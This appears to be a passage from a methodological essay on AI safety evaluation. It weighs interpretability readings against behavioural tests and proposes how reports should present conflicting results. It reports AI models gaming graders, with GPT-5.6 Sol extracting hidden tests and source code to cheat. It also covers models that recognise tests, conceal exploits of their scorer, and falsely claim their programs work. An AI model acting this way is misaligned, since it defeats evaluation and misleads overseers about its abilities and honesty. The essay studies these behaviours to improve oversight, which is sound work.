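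Such experiments are difficult because a sentence denying approval also brings up permission in general, which might itself change the behaviour. Editing the description of the activation and steering the model with the resulting difference is more targeted, but it depends on the reconstructor.

Activations may also contain little information about what a model would have done if its input had been different. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A symbol marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge tried to work out from the autoencoder's description whether the mark had caused the error. Improvements to the autoencoder that helped on most other tasks did not help here, nor did training it beyond the first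 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information may not be in the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that a reading of belief can be valuable simply for detecting a state such as concealment, especially if nobody asked the tool about it. But they note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what someone could infer from the transcript alone. In the expense audit, a careful reader of the transcript would have noticed the missing note and might have guessed that the model was cutting corners. The reading adds only the mention of a grader, so only that mention should count as evidence from the tool.

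### Behaviour first, or equal standing

Researchers disagree about how much weight internal readings deserve. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) and Friedman and Duede (2026) base claims about a model on its behaviour. One reason is that harm comes from behaviour, which people can record without relying on a verbaliser. For example, a model that internally represents a grader but always does honest work has harmed nobody.

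Safety assessments need to predict what a model will do outside the tests, but behavioural tests only sample what it does during them. If the model can tell when it is being tested, more of the same tests won't help. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats interpretability as equal to behavioural testing if the interpretability work meets certain standards.

Internal readings can help investigators find the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The model did odd things like adding chocolate to recipes. Agents that could only talk to the model and use an autoencoder, without seeing any training data, were able to connect these habits to the underlying motive. But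 the descriptions from an autoencoder at a later layer mentioned individual habits and not the motive, so a worrying state can be present even if the readings contain no sign of it.

The researchers could grade the agents' answers because they knew the motive in advance, which nobody does for an ordinary model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods, but Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can confirm why a model answered in Russian, but they may have no independent way to check a description of a hidden goal or a belief about being in a test.

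Šekrst and Geld therefore want researchers to test some of the tool's claims about what a state does by changing the state and watching the model, with stricter checks when a mistake would be more serious. They propose editing the relevant part of a description and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the training score gives that part no support. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the description implies. A reading that passes has correctly predicted behaviour, so someone who puts behaviour first should accept it as evidence. The remaining disagreement is about readings that nobody has been able to test this way. They are too unreliable to settle whether a model is safe, but they may be the only warning available, so they are a good reason to run further tests before release.

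### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an untested warning and a clean result can be combined. Suppose that one in ten models of a certain type has a harmful tendency, so the odds are 1 to 9. A detector that reads activations fires for 80% of models with the tendency and 20% of those without it. A model with the tendency has a 30% chance of passing a behavioural test, and a model without it has a 95% chance. For one particular model, the detector fires but the test is clean. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it has the tendency are

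$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.30}{0.95} \approx 0.14$$

This is a probability of about 12%, so the two results nearly cancel out and leave the probability close to the original 10%.

Suppose the model recognises tests, so that a model with the tendency would pass 90% of the time instead of 30%. The last fraction becomes 0.90/0.95, the odds rise to about 0.42, and the probability is about 30%. The detector alone would have given 31%, so the clean test adds almost no evidence.

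Evaluation awareness is not in itself evidence of harmful intent, because a harmless model may recognise tests just as easily as a harmful one. It weakens a clean test result as evidence that the model is safe, but only to the extent that a harmful model would behave better when it recognised a test.

Multiplying the fractions assumes that the detector and the test are independent once we know whether the model has the tendency. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have it. If they don't recognise tests, 30 of the 100 pass, and independence implies that the detector fires for 24 of those 30. But if all 30 pass by hiding the tendency, and the effort of hiding it sets off the detector, the detector fires for all 30 and the probability rises from 12% to about 15%. If they pass because the test never triggers the tendency, there may be nothing in the activations to detect, so the detector might fire for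 as few as 10 and the probability would be under 6%. Dependence is especially likely if the readings come from the same transcripts as the behavioural result. The transcripts in the Opus 5 card are an extreme case, since the model's behaviour determined which ones the tool examined.

The detector's rates are also hard to know. Researchers can measure them on models with a planted tendency, but such a tendency may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. If the detector really fired for 40% of harmless models instead of 20%, one result would fall from 12% to 7% and the other from 30% to 17%.

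Rough numbers can still help researchers decide what to do next. Ten more clean results on tests that the model recognises would reduce the probability from 30% to only about 20%, even if the tests were independent. A single clean result on a test that it doesn't recognise would reduce it from 30% to 12%.

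## How an evaluation report should present a conflict

People outside an AI company rarely see its transcripts or activations, so they rely on the published report. If the evidence behind a verdict conflicts, they can judge the verdict only if the report describes the conflict. In June 2026, for example, an outside evaluator published three very different scores for one model and endorsed none of them.

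### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

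Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

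| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A small invented example shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 in 10, so the 50% horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 in 10 and the horizon is longer. If the testers discard the four attempts, the rate is 3 in 6 and the horizon is about 16 hours. In general, with $s$ honest successes, $f$ honest failures and $c$ cheating attempts,

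$$\frac{s}{s+f+c} \;\le\; \frac{s}{s+f} \;\le\; \frac{s+c}{s+f+c}$$

Each rule amounts to a guess about what the model would have done if it could not cheat: fail every time, do as well as on its honest attempts, or succeed every time.

The 11.3-hour figure is most useful for comparing models, because METR scores other models by the same rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. It is also the relevant figure for someone who would discard any work a model had cheated on. But it isn't a safe lower limit on Sol's ability, because cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. It could also be too low, since Sol may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats,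 so a different harness might change the figure even if Sol's ability stayed the same.

Cheating seems likely to depend on difficulty. If it didn't, the 71 hours would be the best estimate of ability. But if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding the attempts where it cheated removes mostly failures and makes the model look better than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks, so the interval mainly shows that there wasn't enough data.

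The figure of over 270 hours measures how well Sol can get a pass by any means, which might interest someone who wants to know how easily a model can fool automatic graders. It is not evidence that Sol could complete a project of that length honestly, and METR says it is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements.

A confidence interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule, but not the choice of rule. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If METR had done the same for Sol, it would have reported 11.3 hours with a range of 5 to 40 hours, and readers would not have known that scoring the same runs by a different rule gives 71 hours.

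### What METR's verdict rested on

METR still reached a verdict. It does not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol meets the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol also doesn't reach High, a lower threshold for self-improvement.

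METR deserves credit for making clear that it didn't base its verdict on the three time horizons. But the post omits the benchmark scores that did support the verdict, so readers can't check the most important evidence. It also doesn't give a score that would have led METR to the opposite conclusion.

The post discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

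METR also finds Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring found incidents that the company then reported to METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become *more* worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. The argument is reasonable, but on its own it makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a clean result could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.

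### Several measures of evaluation awareness

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, contains a conflict that is harder to spot. It concerns evaluation awareness, and the evidence is in several different places in a document of more than 200 pages:

| Evidence | Finding for Opus 4.8 | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated audit | Mentions tests more than some recent Claude models, but less than Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Final |
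| AISI's test of unprompted sabotage | Mentions a test at a rate of 26.3% (Opus 4.7: 21.7%) | Early |
| AISI's test of continuing a sabotage attempt | Mentions a test at a rate of 1.2% (Opus 4.7: 3.4%) | Early |
| AISI's question whether a session is real or a synthetic copy | Right 79% of the time (Opus 4.7: 68%) | Early |
| Anthropic's suppression of test awareness | More deception, help with misuse and omissions | Earlier snapshot |

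AISI measured how often the models mentioned a test in two settings. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, one rate rose by about a fifth and the other fell by about two thirds. In the sabotage test, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has opportunities to undermine safety research. In the continuation test, AISI inserts earlier reasoning and actions in which such an attempt is already under way. Perhaps a model that starts partway through a task has less occasion to consider its situation. An average of the two rates would have been about 13% for Opus 4.7 and 14% for Opus 4.8, which looks like almost no change.

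Anthropic also reports results from Petri, a public audit tool maintained by Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. The card's section on Petri lists reasons to expect less realism than in Anthropic's own audit: Petri uses 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many, and simulates every user and tool. The section doesn't reject any of Petri's scores on these grounds, and it doesn't discuss the awareness score separately. Some readers still thought that Petri's awareness scores contradicted those from the internal audit, and that Anthropic had dismissed them as wrong. If the two audits do disagree, a sentence explaining why would have saved readers from guessing.

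Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. It gives three main reasons for thinking evaluation awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its assessment.

Monitoring of Opus 4.8's use inside Anthropic found little concerning behaviour. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real use rather than a simulation. However, Anthropic notes that it used Opus 4.8 less before release than it had used Mythos Preview, so there were fewer chances to see rare problems.

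Anthropic also made part of the audit more realistic by giving the model real tools and starting from real coding sessions. It then asked Opus 4.8 how likely each transcript was to be a test. The model easily recognised the fully simulated transcripts but had trouble telling the realistic ones from 89 genuine sessions. Anthropic cautions that the realistic transcripts consisted almost entirely of text from real sessions, with a few synthetic turns at the end, and that a malicious model could easily give misleading answers.

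The remaining reason comes from experiments that suppress test awareness, such as the one on Opus 4.6. Subtracting the test-awareness vectors modestly increased misbehaviour, but not self-preservation or power-seeking. Subtracting vectors for unrelated concepts also increased misbehaviour, though by less, and one of these vectors reduced mentions of testing about as much as the test-awareness vectors did. The intervention also made the model's output worse overall. So part of the increase in misbehaviour may be unrelated to test awareness.

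This result is less reassuring than its place in the argument suggests. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested may make the model slightly more honest, forthcoming and thorough. If so, simulated tests slightly overstate how honest the model is when it thinks it is dealing with real users. The card reports the effect of suppressing this awareness in a separate section, far from the headline honesty scores. Printing the two together would let readers see how much of the improvement over Opus 4.7 remains when awareness is suppressed.

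Claude models conducted most of the audits and judged most of the transcripts, so their agreement may reflect shared blind spots. Petri is more independent because its judges came from three companies. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the assessment with its internal discussions. Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate but objected that no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, meaning good behaviour that serves only to score well in training. Anthropic published the objection and agreed with it. Other developers could copy this practice, preferably with a reviewer from outside the model family being assessed.

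### Visible and hidden references to a grader

In the card, Anthropic also uses transcripts and internal readings to compare how often Opus 4.8 considered how a grader would judge its work. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning included speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. In the internal readings, a natural-language autoencoder found signs of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one.

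The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that 98% of the problem is hidden. The 0.1% covers only attempts to please a grader at the task's expense, while the 5% covers any unspoken reference to a grader. The closest internal equivalent to the 0.1% is the 0.5% rate for readings that a classifier judged "exploitative", which also includes episodes where the prompt itself mentioned grading.

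Anthropic puts good caveats right next to the numbers. It says that it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates and that the 5% is an average over training, so it may not hold for the final model. It published the figures as an indication that reading a model's visible reasoning may not be enough.

### Correct reports that cite the wrong evidence

Adding internal readings to a report doesn't help if they have no bearing on its conclusions. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, studied this with 60 passages from laws and other documents on AI policy. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on what each passage required and of whom, citing evidence for its findings. Yoo kept the passages and instructions fixed and varied the evidence in ten ways, which produced 600 reports.

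In the surface condition, the evidence consisted of key sentences from the passage. In the internal condition, it came from the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the passage, and included the labels of active features. A hybrid condition combined the two. In the *shuffled control*, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and Yoo did not tell the auditing model. Human reviewers then scored all 60 reports from each of these four conditions on a scale from 1 to 5:

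| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

In the shuffled control, all 60 reports got the worst possible score for misuse, 5, and 39 of them also scored at least 4 for correctness. Those 39 could be largely right because the auditing model had the passage in front of it. Someone who checked only whether their conclusions were sensible would have approved them without noticing that the evidence was about something else. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

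Counting citations would not have revealed the problem either. Reports cited an average of about 10 pieces of evidence with the right internal readings, about 9.7 with the wrong ones, and 3.9 in the surface condition. The auditing model cited readable feature labels especially often, using 93% of them when they belonged to the passage and 96% when they didn't.

The hybrid reports were the most useful, but Yoo warns against concluding that the combination caused this. The hybrid packages contained 23 items on average, compared with 3 in the surface condition, so the difference may come from the amount of evidence.

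The study has other limits. Both models are small, only one model did the auditing, and nobody tested whether the shuffled evidence would mislead people. More importantly, the passage determines what a correct report contains, and Gemma's activations can add little to it. In a safety assessment, evaluators may want to know about the model's internal state itself. Internal evidence could therefore be much more useful there than in Yoo's study, but evaluators would have no passage to check it against.

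Before relying on internal readings, a developer can easily run the same control by giving its reviewers readings from unrelated transcripts and checking whether they still reach the same conclusion. If they do, the original readings weren't supporting that conclusion.

### What to put in the report

Yoo notes that assurance standards, which govern formal audits in other fields, ask auditors to connect their conclusions to "sufficient and appropriate" evidence. The shuffled reports had plenty of evidence, but it was not appropriate. Early audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act also drew criticism for leaving the audit criteria and the relevance of the evidence underspecified. When results conflict, a reader needs to know the following:

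1. *The measure that the evaluators chose in advance*, with its scoring rule and harness. For Sol, this is the standard rule that gives 11.3 hours. It should come first even if the evaluators have since lost confidence in it, because they could not have picked it to suit the outcome.
2. *The result under every other scoring rule that a reasonable reader might prefer*, with its uncertainty. This includes rules that make the verdict look worse.
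3. *Every result that the evaluators discounted, and why*. They should also report what happened when they removed the supposed cause, or state that they didn't try.
4. *What the transcripts show without any internal tools, and what the tools add*. In the CHIVE experiments, the tools added nothing measurable to what a good reader could infer. The report should also say how the evaluators chose the transcripts, since those behind the Opus 5 readings had already raised alarms.
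5. *The version of the model behind each result*. If an important result comes from an earlier snapshot, the evaluators should repeat at least part of the test on the released one.
6. *What finding would reverse the verdict*. This should be specific enough for someone else to go and look for it.

An outside evaluator should also say who could change or block the report, as METR did. All of this belongs next to the verdict, because readers can easily miss a conflict they have to piece together from three sections of a long document, even if every sentence is accurate.

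### A specimen entry

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether an invented model, K, claims that its programs work when they don't. The company has decided in advance that it will release K only if this happens on less than 4% of tasks. An entry in the report might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure chosen in advance | Share of 2,000 different programming tasks on which K's last message falsely claims success. Time limit: 30 minutes. |
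| Result | 110 of 2,000, or 5.5% (95% interval: 4.6% to 6.6%). **This is above the 4% limit.** |
| Other scoring rules | Leaving out the 100 tasks on which K ran out of time: 50 of 1,900, or 2.6%. Repeating those 100 tasks with a 60-minute limit: 54 of 2,000, or 2.7% (2.1% to 3.5%). |
| Discounted result | 60 false claims from tasks on which K ran out of time. We think K had no chance to run its tests. With more time, it made false claims on only 4 of the same 100 tasks. |
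| Transcripts alone | In 41 of the 50 other cases, K skipped the tests and did not say so. |
| Added by internal tools | Readings mentioned a grader in 21 of these 50 cases, and reviewers blamed the grader. They did so in 19 cases when we gave them readings from unrelated tasks. We therefore give the readings no weight. |
| Version | All tasks: released version. Internal readings: a snapshot from three weeks earlier. |
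| Verdict | Acceptable with a limit of 60 minutes or more. Not acceptable with 30 minutes. |
| What would reverse it | A rate above 4% on 2,000 new tasks with the 60-minute limit, or on a similar number of real users' tasks. |

Most of the 60 false claims disappeared when K had more time, so the developer has a good argument for discounting them. But a customer who gives K only 30 minutes will still get a false claim on about one task in 18. Keeping the original result at the top makes the entry useful to that customer too, and prevents the developer from quietly replacing a failed test with one that K passed. The verdict also includes the condition it depends on.

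### Whether decision-makers need one number

One can reasonably object to reporting several figures. Releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, and an official with a dozen reports to read may not have time for three scoring rules. People may also quote whichever figure suits them, or compare figures that aren't comparable, as some outlets did with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores. And tracking a trend over several years requires one consistent measure.

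The last point is a good argument for choosing one measure in advance and always reporting it first, but not for leaving out the others. A decision-maker has to reach one decision, but can base it on several numbers. METR gave three figures (11.3, 71 and 270 hours) and a single verdict. A combined figure would have been worse than any of the three. Their average is about 117 hours, which no scoring rule produces and nobody could interpret.

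How much detail a decision-maker needs depends on where the threshold lies. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 4 hours. Sol is above this limit under all three rules, and so are both of METR's confidence intervals. The evaluators can then say in the summary that the model exceeds the limit however the cheating is scored, and leave the rest to an appendix. If the limit is 100 hours, two of the estimates fall below it and one above, and the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends far beyond it. If the summary gave only one number, readers would not see that the answer depends on the scoring rule.

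In that case, the regulator has to decide whether it would be worse to impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them or to fail to impose them on one that does. Evaluators can say how plausible they find each scoring rule, but they aren't in a position to make that decision, and they would largely be making it if they reported only their preferred figure.
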